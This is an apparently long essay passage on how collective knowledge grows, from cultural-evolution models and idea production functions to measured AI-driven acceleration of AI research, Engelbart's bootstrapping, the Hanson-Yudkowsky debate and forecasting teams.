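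In Creanza and colleagues' model, contact between groups produces a burst of new combinations of tools, because each group has tools the other lacks. If contact is rare, most of the gain then fades, since the population is still too small to keep so many tools. The gain can last if one of the new tools produces more food, because the population then grows, and a larger population invents and keeps more tools.

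### Too much variety

These gains depend on groups first developing different tools. In *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021) simulated people who had to develop two separate lines of products before combining them. This took 65 per cent longer when everyone was connected to everyone else than in a random network of the same size with fewer connections. The first good product spread to the whole group so quickly that people neglected the other line. But dividing a network into clusters slowed the spread of the final product and made it more likely to die out. No arrangement was best at every population size and number of connections.

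Variety also makes it harder for people to work together. In a simulation by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people can learn only a limited amount, so they have to choose between knowing one subject well and many subjects badly. Specialists know more between them, but they have less knowledge in common and find it harder to coordinate. Larger populations can support more specialisation. A doctor in a small town has to know a little about most illnesses, while one in New York can spend a career on part of the kidney.

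Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that variety has the most potential of the three factors, because the number of possible combinations is almost unlimited. That may be true, but a physicist and a historian can combine their ideas only if at least one of them learns a good deal of the other's subject.

### The same brains

Anatomically modern humans evolved between 160,000 and 200,000 years ago. According to Creanza and colleagues, the full range of modern behaviour appeared only about 45,000 years ago, and farming, writing and science came much later. A baby born 40,000 years ago could probably have become an engineer if raised in a modern city. So collective capability can increase enormously while people's brains stay much the same.

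*The acheulean handaxe* describes a problem with the idea, which some researchers suspect is true, that a late change in the brain made modern behaviour possible. Many signs of modern behaviour appear at African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, disappear between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and return later. A better brain would explain why they appeared, but not why they vanished. Small, isolated populations that kept losing what they had learned would explain both, though so might changes in climate.

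The evidence is clearer for recent history. No government could have sent anyone to the Moon in 1900, but the United States did it in 1969. Human brains cannot have evolved much in that time. Better food and more schooling probably made people somewhat better at solving problems, but they can't account for most of the difference. Engineers in 1969 also had rockets, computers and the physics discovered since 1900.

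This shows that a civilisation can come to do far more than before without any improvement in its members' brains. Brains still seem to matter, though, since other apes have lived in groups for millions of years without building anything like a rocket.

Past growth also doesn't guarantee future growth. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) argues that brains grew over the last few million years because larger ones could hold more learned knowledge, until the difficulty of giving birth to large-headed babies limited their size. Since then, people have made room for more knowledge by dividing it among specialists, teaching it better and spending longer in education. Time in education has a limit, since someone who trained until 60 would have little time left to use what they had learned.

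In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman conclude that faithful copying and gradual accumulation cannot fully explain what makes human culture special, because both also occur in other species. Leafcutter ants, for example, have passed the fungus they farm from colony to colony for millions of years, and it has changed along the way. Morgan and Feldman think the important difference is that human culture is open-ended. There seems to be no limit to the kinds of thing people can learn and pass on, whereas ants may get better at growing fungus but will never make music or build spacecraft.

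If Morgan and Feldman are right, humanity is unlikely to run out of things to invent, but that doesn't guarantee it will keep inventing them at any particular rate, or at all. Creanza and colleagues' model also sets no limit on the number of possible tools, yet in it the tool collection of a population of constant size eventually stops growing, because the population loses old tools as fast as it invents new ones.

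## How knowledge feeds the growth of more knowledge

Modern societies forget much less than the populations in Creanza and colleagues' model, because they write things down and keep many copies. Economists who study the past two centuries therefore mostly leave forgetting out and ask whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder. That largely determines whether a civilisation that keeps learning will speed up, hold steady or slow down.

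### An equation for new ideas

An idea production function relates the rate of new knowledge to the number of researchers and the stock of existing knowledge. The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual form in 1995:

dA/dt = c L^p A^q

Here A is the stock of knowledge, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant that sets the units. The left-hand side is the amount of knowledge the researchers add per year. Nobody can count ideas, so economists measure A by its effects, such as how much workers produce with a given amount of equipment, or how many transistors fit on a chip.

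The exponent p measures how much more is discovered when more people do research at the same time. If p is 1, twice as many researchers discover twice as much. If p is 0.5, they discover only 41 per cent more, perhaps because many of them are racing to make the same discovery.

The exponent q describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Knowledge gives researchers better tools, such as calculus and the microscope, but new discoveries also get harder to make because earlier researchers have already made the easy ones. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares this to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and the ones left are deeper and shrewder. If q is 1, better tools help enough that a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing by the same percentage every year. If q is 0, the two effects cancel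 out and the same researchers add a constant amount each year. If q is neg, they add less each year.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, c L^p A^(q − 1). This stays constant only if L^p grows as fast as A^(1 − q), so

steady growth rate of knowledge = p × growth rate of researchers / (1 − q)

With p = 1 and q = −2, knowledge grows by 1 per cent a year if the number of researchers grows by 3 per cent a year. Each time knowledge doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to maintain the same growth rate.

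The number of researchers may itself depend on knowledge, for example because better farming feeds more people. If L grows as A^s, the equation becomes

dA/dt = c A^(ps + q)

When ps + q is greater than 1, growth is explosive, meaning that each doubling of A takes less time than the last and A becomes infinite at a definite date. With p = 1 and q = −2, that happens only if s is greater than 3. The table uses these values of p and q, and in every case knowledge starts out growing at 1 per cent a year.

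| Number of researchers | What happens to knowledge |
|---|---|
| Shrinks by 1 per cent a year | Never rises more than 59 per cent above its starting level |
| Stays constant | Doubles in 233 years, then takes another 1,867 to double again |
| Grows by 3 per cent a year | Grows by 1 per cent a year, doubling about every 70 years |
| Grows as A² | Doubles in 100 years, then in another 200 |
| Grows as A³ | Grows by 1 per cent a year |
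| Grows as A⁴ | Doubles in 50 years, then in another 25, and becomes infinite after 100 |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so an equation that gives an infinite value at a finite date must stop applying before then. Something the equation leaves out, such as energy or time for experiments, would run short first. But the quantity could grow a great deal before that happens. Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. By comparison, exponential growth at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold increase.

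### A million years of population growth

In *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993), Michael Kremer tested the explosive case on the longest record available. He assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone else can then use the invention for free, so more people means faster progress. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that before modern times better technology increased the population but left people about as poor as before.

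For example, suppose that land is fixed and output is proportional to A × L^(2/3). Output per person then stays constant only if L grows in proportion to A³, so s is 3, which is exactly on the boundary when q is −2. In Kremer's simplest model q is 1, so growth is explosive for any positive s, and the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

The historical estimates fit this surprisingly well. World population grew by well under 0.1 per cent a year before 1500, by about half a per cent in the nineteenth century and by about 2 per cent in the 1960s. However, the early numbers are little more than educated guesses, and a rising growth rate could have other causes.

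Kremer therefore looked for something closer to an experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut several parts of the world off from each other. The larger ones would have started with more people, so they should have had more inventors and developed better technology and denser populations. By about 1500, according to his figures, there were 4.9 people per square kilometre in Europe, Asia and Africa combined, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. Tasmania's density was roughly the same as Australia's. The population of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, had died out thousands of years earlier.

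The ranking is right, but there are only five regions, and they differ in more than size. Much of Australia is desert, while Eurasia had most of the animals and many of the crops that people could domesticate. The population of the Americas before Columbus is also very uncertain. Kremer used 14 million, and some estimates exceed 50 million. A population of 50 million would raise the density to about 1.3, still well below the figure for Europe, Asia and Africa. So the comparison supports Kremer's theory but does not distinguish it from the obvious alternatives.

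The pattern ended in the 1960s. World population has more than doubled since then, but its growth rate has fallen from about 2 per cent to less than 1, because people usually have fewer children as they get richer. Better technology still made research possible, but it no longer sped up growth in the number of people who could do it. Thorstad cites a well-known model from 1960 in which population growth kept accelerating until the population became infinite in 2026.

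### Harder ideas

Research kept going because a growing share of people became researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues asked what the extra researchers achieved. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research was meant to improve, divided by the number of researchers. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

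Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took 18 times as much research effort. In the United States economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed somewhat. Research productivity, the growth achieved per unit of research effort, had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

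Thorstad gives similar figures for medicine and farming. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991 rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, but crop yields grew 15 per cent more slowly.

With p = 1, the chip figures imply that 1 − q is about 0.2 and q is about 0.8, because research effort grew by nearly 7 per cent a year while the number of transistors grew by about 35 per cent. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate 1 − q at 3.1, which is why −2 is a reasonable value for q in the worked cases. To keep growing at the same rate after each doubling, chipmakers needed only about 15 per cent more research effort, whereas the economy as a whole needed nearly nine times its previous effort. Chips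 are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but for the amount of progress made, chip ideas became harder to find unusually slowly. A feedback loop in chip design alone would be explosive for any s above 0.2.

The measure treats every doubling as the same amount of output. Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper puts the best circuits at 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If we counted the transistors each researcher added instead of the percentage increase, research productivity would appear to have soared. Bloom and colleagues' use of percentages makes sense for predicting growth rates, because an economy that adds the same absolute amount each year grows by a smaller percentage each year. Some of the decline in research productivity may also come from researchers duplicating each other's work, in which case p is below 1 and ideas have not become as hard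 to find as the measure suggests.

### Fewer people

If steady growth needs a growing number of researchers, a shrinking population is a serious problem. In many countries women now have fewer than two children on average, and the share of people who do research can't rise forever. In standard models the population is constant or growing. Jones modelled a steadily shrinking one in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) and found that knowledge levelled off as the population fell towards zero.

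The 59 per cent in the table comes from the same calculation. If the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years of work by today's number of researchers. With q = −2, that is enough to multiply knowledge by the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. The equation also assumes that nobody forgets anything. If a much smaller population struggled to keep up its most difficult skills, as Henrich thinks the Tasmanians did, the outcome could be worse.

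The ceiling is a long way off. The number of researchers could rise for decades even as the population falls, because many people in poorer countries who could become good researchers never get the chance. Birth rates might also recover. Jones's result is best read as a warning about population decline that continues for centuries, and it would not hold if machines could do the research.

### Whether science is slowing down

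Researchers studying scientific papers have reached similar conclusions, though the evidence is weaker. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They measured disruption with a score, D, which is high when later papers cite a work but not its references. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field.

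Two objections apply directly to this result. Petersen and colleagues argue that longer reference lists lower D, and reference lists have grown. Holst and colleagues found that papers with missing references get the maximum score, and such records are more common among older papers. In 2025 Park and colleagues replied to Holst's team that disruptiveness still declined when they used their critics' data and left those papers out. The decline may therefore be real, but its size depends heavily on how researchers clean the data.

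Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year had stayed roughly constant. Average disruptiveness fell because scientists published many more papers of other kinds. This is much less alarming than a collapse in discovery, and it matches Bloom and colleagues' finding that steady progress in chips needed more and more research.

Johan Chu and James Evans studied what happens as a field grows in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), which covers 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1 per cent of papers received 1.5 per cent of the citations. That share was 5.7 per cent at 100,000 papers a year. Chu and Evans suggest that when so many papers appear, scientists can't read most of them, so they rely on well-known ones, and new ideas rarely get enough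 attention to displace old ones.

Citations are an imperfect measure of this. A field may keep citing the same papers because they were right, and authors often cite a famous paper out of habit while working on something new. But if Chu and Evans are correct, p is well below 1 in large fields, and adding researchers, human or machine, to a crowded field would achieve less than starting a new one.

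### Chollet's claim of linear progress

François Chollet used a version of this argument against the intelligence explosion. He wrote that civilisation already improves itself, because better tools help people make better tools, and that the result has been "measurably linear progress". In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920, and medicine had improved at a steady rate for decades. He thought AI would become part of this process without changing its pace much.

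Some evidence supports his claim about physics. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen (2018) asked physicists to compare pairs of discoveries that had won Nobel Prizes. The physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s highest and saw no improvement later in the century, although far more people were doing physics by then.

Chollet went further and denied that any complex real system grows exponentially by improving itself. Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that world GDP is an obvious counterexample. World output is more than ten times what it was in 1950, and it has grown by a percentage each year, not by a fixed amount. Chollet had listed feedback loops such as robots that make better robots, armies that conquer the means to expand, and investments that earn money to invest. Yudkowsky agreed that such loops are everywhere but said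 that they run at very different speeds, and a nuclear bomb is also a feedback loop, in which neutrons release more neutrons.

Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Harris reports a finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in computers brought only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Progress in computer chess is therefore exponential if measured by hardware but linear if measured by chess ratings, so calling it "linear" means little without specifying the measure.

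Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he blamed this mostly on inefficient human bureaucracies and expected a single, well-organised machine to avoid the problem. Bureaucracy probably explains some of it, but is a less convincing explanation for chips, because competing companies had strong reasons to cut waste and still needed 18 times the research effort. Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that people can copy what software has learned. Chollet's evidence comes from a period when governments, universities and companies decided how many researchers to hire, and scientific progress had little effect on that number. If machines can do research, progress in AI adds researchers directly.

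### Machines as researchers

Full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models, according to a paper by Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from several AI companies, as reported in InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

A larger workforce does not cause an explosion by itself. Suppose the number of researchers suddenly grows a thousandfold and then stays constant. With p = 1, q = −2 and growth of 1 per cent a year before the increase, knowledge would double in about three months. The second doubling would take nearly two years, the third 15 years and the fourth almost 120 years. Growth can continue to accelerate only if the machines keep getting better or more numerous as knowledge increases.

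Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure whether they do. They define A as algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find ways to reach the same level of capability with less computation. By their figures, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had become 700 times cheaper in computation by 2026. They call growth a self-sustaining acceleration if AI progress would speed up even with no additional people or computers. In the notation above, this happens when

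p/(1 − q) × s > 1

which is the condition ps + q > 1 rearranged, for q below 1. The first factor is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Since both have roughly tripled each year, the return is about 1.

The second factor, s, depends on how much an increase in efficiency improves AI models and how much the improved models add to research. Cunningham and colleagues measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double effective research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

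The estimate of how much each point adds is much rougher. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, reported that its staff thought they were four times as productive with Claude. Claude had gained 16 points over the period in question, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9 per cent per point, below the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4 per cent.

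Other inputs could move the answer the opposite way. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the estimates they cite range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to ten times. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent per point, so the 9 per cent would be enough. In a July note for METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, two of these researchers call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They also think the amount each point adds to research is rising.

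Even if the condition holds, it may not hold for long. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic. If kernels already use half of a chip's capacity, no amount of research can make them more than twice as efficient. If AI improves one part of the training process and people have to improve another, the second part soon limits the whole. The result would be a temporary spurt of growth. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and many people who use such agents say the agents still pick only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements.

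AI progress could also accelerate in some areas and not others. Research on algorithms is relatively easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a program runs faster. AI might therefore improve very quickly at programming and mathematics but much more slowly at work whose results are harder to judge.

Money and hardware add further feedback loops, because better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, model these loops across the economy and find that growth becomes explosive once machines do 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector. Automating 8 per cent would double the growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in ordinary production, because returns in chip research have diminished slowly.

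The 13 per cent figure depends on a strong assumption about how tasks combine. In Davidson and colleagues' model, enough machine work can always make up for a shortage of work that only people can do. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that tasks are more like links in a chain, so the remaining human tasks would hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but show that machines could still overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. They add that an economy only just past the threshold might not show it for decades.

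### How much AI has sped up AI research

Direct measurements are scarce, and most of the large ones come from people judging their own work. In METR's controlled trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that in a later trial some of the same programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the programmers and tasks that gained most from AI.

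People's own estimates are higher. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Anthropic's figures for code need a similar correction. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time on code, eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8). If AI mostly speeds up less important code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It could be lower still if the new code is wordier than the old. The Decoder reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, which Amdahl's law would predict.

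Anthropic also reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, with people giving only general direction, up from about 1 per cent earlier in the year. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The share is also hard to convert into a speedup, since Claude may be leading the work that was easiest to hand over.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the statement was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. The company considered a higher figure than twofold plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

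The most thorough outside check came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI had caused most of it, perhaps 80 per cent.

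The estimate depends on which models and methods go into it. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports an acceleration of about 1.7 times before METR included Anthropic's unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

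Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said publishing it would have shown competitors how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. That makes the assessment better evidence than the company's own figures, but the public still has to take much of it on trust.

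Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if that were accurate, research overall could still be going only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if about 45 per cent of the original time went on things AI did not speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

A twofold speed-up also doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. It does so only if each improvement in the models speeds up research enough to produce the next improvement at least as quickly. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks.

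Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a post from September, calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, 9 per cent against a threshold of 15, put the loop much closer to sustaining itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons: AI could automate only short pieces of research, each advance was harder than the last, further progress would need exponentially more money and computation, and the pace of AI progress had not yet increased. METR's findings are evidence against the last reason, at least at one company, but do little to weaken the other three. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, like Naam, have concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

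The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI models to progress in AI research as they have in mathematics, where they went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields, he argues, a machine can find many results by trying known techniques that nobody had the patience to apply. But a machine can check a proof with little computation, whereas a new training method usually has to be tested on a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work besides the final training of its products.

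## Organising people better, with and without machines

AI companies now use the results of research to speed up the research itself. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, proposed doing this with people, whose tools and methods would improve while their brains stayed the same. He thought society's problems were growing faster than its ability to handle them, and that better organisation of human thought could close the gap.

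### Engelbart's plan

Engelbart doubted that intelligence limited most people's achievements. People think in small steps, so they solve complicated problems by breaking them into manageable pieces. Physical tools, language, methods of working, and training help them do this. People can redesign all four, and he expected an improvement in one to lead to improvements in the others.

Engelbart wanted to start with computer programmers. Their work is easy to test, because a program either runs properly or doesn't, and computers could already read the material they worked on. The most important reason was that his own researchers had to write programs, so they could use any better programming tools they built to build the next ones. He called this feedback "regenerative", and later called it bootstrapping. He recommended giving four to six people the freedom to make quick, rough tools for their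 own job. If the tools worked, the improvement would be obvious without careful measurement. If there was no obvious gain after about a year, he recommended a more scientific approach.

In one passage of the report, a fictional character demonstrating an imaginary system says that three people working together through computers are perhaps ten times as effective as three people without them, but this figure is not a measurement.

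Engelbart's laboratory then built much of that system. In December 1968 he demonstrated a mouse, linked documents, on-screen editing and video conferencing to an audience of computer professionals, most of whom had never seen anything similar. But he never established how much more his team could do with these tools. *Advanced intellect-augmentation techniques*, his later report on using them for everyday work, gives a "subjective impression" of the experience.

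### Why it did not run away

The economist Robin Hanson asked in 2008 why the plan had not gone much further. His question began a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better ones, until it can enter and dominate most industries. Engelbart's team was the closest real example he knew. It understood the most powerful invention of the century before almost anyone else and had a skilled staff devoted to improving its own tools. Yet it displaced nobody and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

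Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Yudkowsky agreed that the team could not have outrun the world, but he explained it by the weakness of the feedback. Suppose a new tool raises a team's productivity by an amount g, and this leads to a further gain k times as large, then another k times as large as that. If k is less than 1, the gains add up to

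g + gk + gk² + … = g/(1 − k)

With a first gain of 20 per cent and k = 0.1, the total gain is only about 22 per cent. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's tools to a program that speeds up other programs. Such a program can also speed itself up, but only once, because the faster version finds no improvements that the slower one missed.

He gave two reasons to expect a small k. First, a word processor makes typing and revising easier, but it can't help with the hidden mental work of finding a good argument. If Engelbart overestimated the mechanical share of writing by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20 per cent would really be 2 per cent. Second, most of a small team's progress comes from outside. A team that creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses gains only 0.5 per cent from becoming 50 per cent more productive.

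Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, so it can't settle the argument about AI. Hanson thought a small group of machines would face the same shortage of outside insights, while Yudkowsky thought machines that could do the outside work themselves would avoid it.

The failure also had more ordinary causes. According to *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002), several people who had built Engelbart's system left in 1970 and 1971 for PARC, Xerox's new research centre nearby. Engelbart had volunteered to run the information centre for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, hoping that its users would adopt his system. Most wanted only a library, and simpler email programs were good enough for their messages. His staff disagreed about whether they were doing research or running a service.

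In 1972 Engelbart divided the staff into four groups that had to meet for at least two hours a week, partly to discuss how the laboratory worked. Members complained that he developed ideas alone and then surprised everyone with them. A consultant found a largely unacknowledged clash of values and said that relations with the leader dominated the laboratory more than they do most workplaces. Bardini and Friedewald also blame a fashionable self-improvement course that many of the staff took. That part of their account is weaker because it relies on a lightly fictionalised memoir, while the rest draws on the laboratory's own memos.

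Engelbart's team had trouble working together even with the world's best tools for collaboration. In 1962 he had listed methods and training alongside machines, but the machines turned out to be the easier part. The mouse and linked documents spread without him and now help billions of people, which has raised humanity's collective capability without giving their inventors any lasting lead.

### Networks that wake up

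Others put their hopes in connecting everybody. In the 1930s the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "World Brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that experts would update and people everywhere could consult on microfilm. Wikipedia has achieved much of this, though with volunteers instead of experts. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, count it among the largest collaborative projects in history.

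Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics, wanted the "Global Brain" to think for itself, whereas an encyclopaedia only helps people think. In the 1990s he and Johan Bollen built a network of web pages, one for each of 150 common nouns. When a visitor went from page A to page B, the link from A to B grew stronger, as connections in a brain are thought to do. The link from B to A also grew slightly stronger, and if the visitor continued to C, so did a direct link from A to C. The network learned sensible associations between words, although none of its users had set out to teach it. This is a form of collective learning, and shops use something similar to recommend products, but it is still far from solving a problem that none of the users can solve.

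In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed four ways technology might create superhuman intelligence. One was that large computer networks "and their associated users" might wake up as a single superhuman entity. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building AI from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He also said that a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test.

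Vinge wanted researchers to design software for teams that outperform their members, treating the team as a "combination organism". The software might keep the group's attention on one question and separate people's expertise from their egos. But he thought the internet was advancing fastest. He already saw a "group mind" in Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, where administrators helped each other run computers that would otherwise have been too complicated to manage. He did not think this path was obviously safer than AI. Amplifying the intelligence of a few individuals could create a sinister elite, and he noted that human aggression has evolved over millions of years.

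Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Billions of people have joined the internet since he said this, but it has not become superhumanly intelligent. It did supply the text that language models learned from, so it may still prove essential as training data for the kind of machine that Vinge expected to be harder to build.

Bostrom takes seriously the idea that the internet could wake up, but he doubts it would happen spontaneously, because things that engineers struggle to build on purpose rarely appear by accident. He finds it more plausible that many people would gradually add better search, better ways of representing data and more capable software agents, until somebody supplied a "final missing constituent" and the whole system rapidly became superintelligent. Most of the new intelligence in that scenario, however, would belong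 to the software.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom is more cautious about networks and organisations in general. He thinks they might eventually produce a weak form of collective superintelligence, but expects them mainly to make people gradually better at solving problems, including the problem of building AI. He says any such collective is limited by the abilities of its members, the effort of passing information between them, and the distortions and waste found in all human organisations. Inventions such as reliable lie detectors could ease these limits by making it easier to trust strangers and harder for officials to mislead each other. Organisation is already improving, whereas breeding or engineering cleverer people would take decades. But better organisation expands what people can do together without improving the quality of any one person's thinking, so Bostrom expects the gains to be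 narrower.

This seems about right for everything people had tried by 2014. But Engelbart and Vinge both expected groups to gain more from computers than individuals would, and researchers have since measured some of those gains.

### Forecasting teams and markets

The best evidence comes from forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament on questions such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. Forecasters gave probabilities, and the organisers scored each one by its squared distance from the outcome. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.2² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

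The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped to lead. It recruited thousands of volunteers and assigned many of them at random to different ways of working. Training that took less than an hour improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent. The project also put its best forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Tetlock and Dan Gardner (2015) report in *Superforecasting* that ordinary teams beat the average of unconnected individuals by about 10 per cent, prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20 per cent, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30 per cent.

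In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60 per cent. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared markets with teams on 261 questions, using more than 2,400 people. The markets were more accurate than a simple average of people's forecasts. The teams became more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then pushed the combined probability further from 50 per cent. That last step makes sense because forecasters may each hold different evidence. If three people start from even odds, find separate evidence and each arrive at 70 per cent, their combined evidence justifies about 93 per cent.

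Journalists have often repeated that superforecasters were 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secrets. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin found in 2022 that this figure came from comparing the project's best combined forecasts with the prices in a prediction market that analysts used, and that much of the gap probably came from how the forecasts were combined. The figure is therefore good evidence that organisation matters, but it does little to show that amateurs know more than intelligence analysts.

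These are the best-tested improvements in collective judgement. A government that is 20 per cent less wrong about wars could save many lives. But the gains are in the tens of per cent, on questions that mostly resolve within a year, and somebody has to think of the questions first.

### Machines that help groups talk

Forecasts are easy to combine because they are numbers. Opinions are harder, and here language models can help. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that mediates between small groups of people in Britain who disagree about politics. It works in stages:

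1. Each person writes down an opinion on the question.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner from these predictions.
4. People criticise the result, and the system drafts again.

More than 5,000 people took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and the groups' views moved closer together. The revised statements also gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. The human mediators were ordinary participants whom the researchers paid to write good statements, so a professional might have done better. Participants judged whether they agreed with a statement, not whether it was true. A group can unanimously accept a statement that is vague or mistaken,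 and the system does not check for either.

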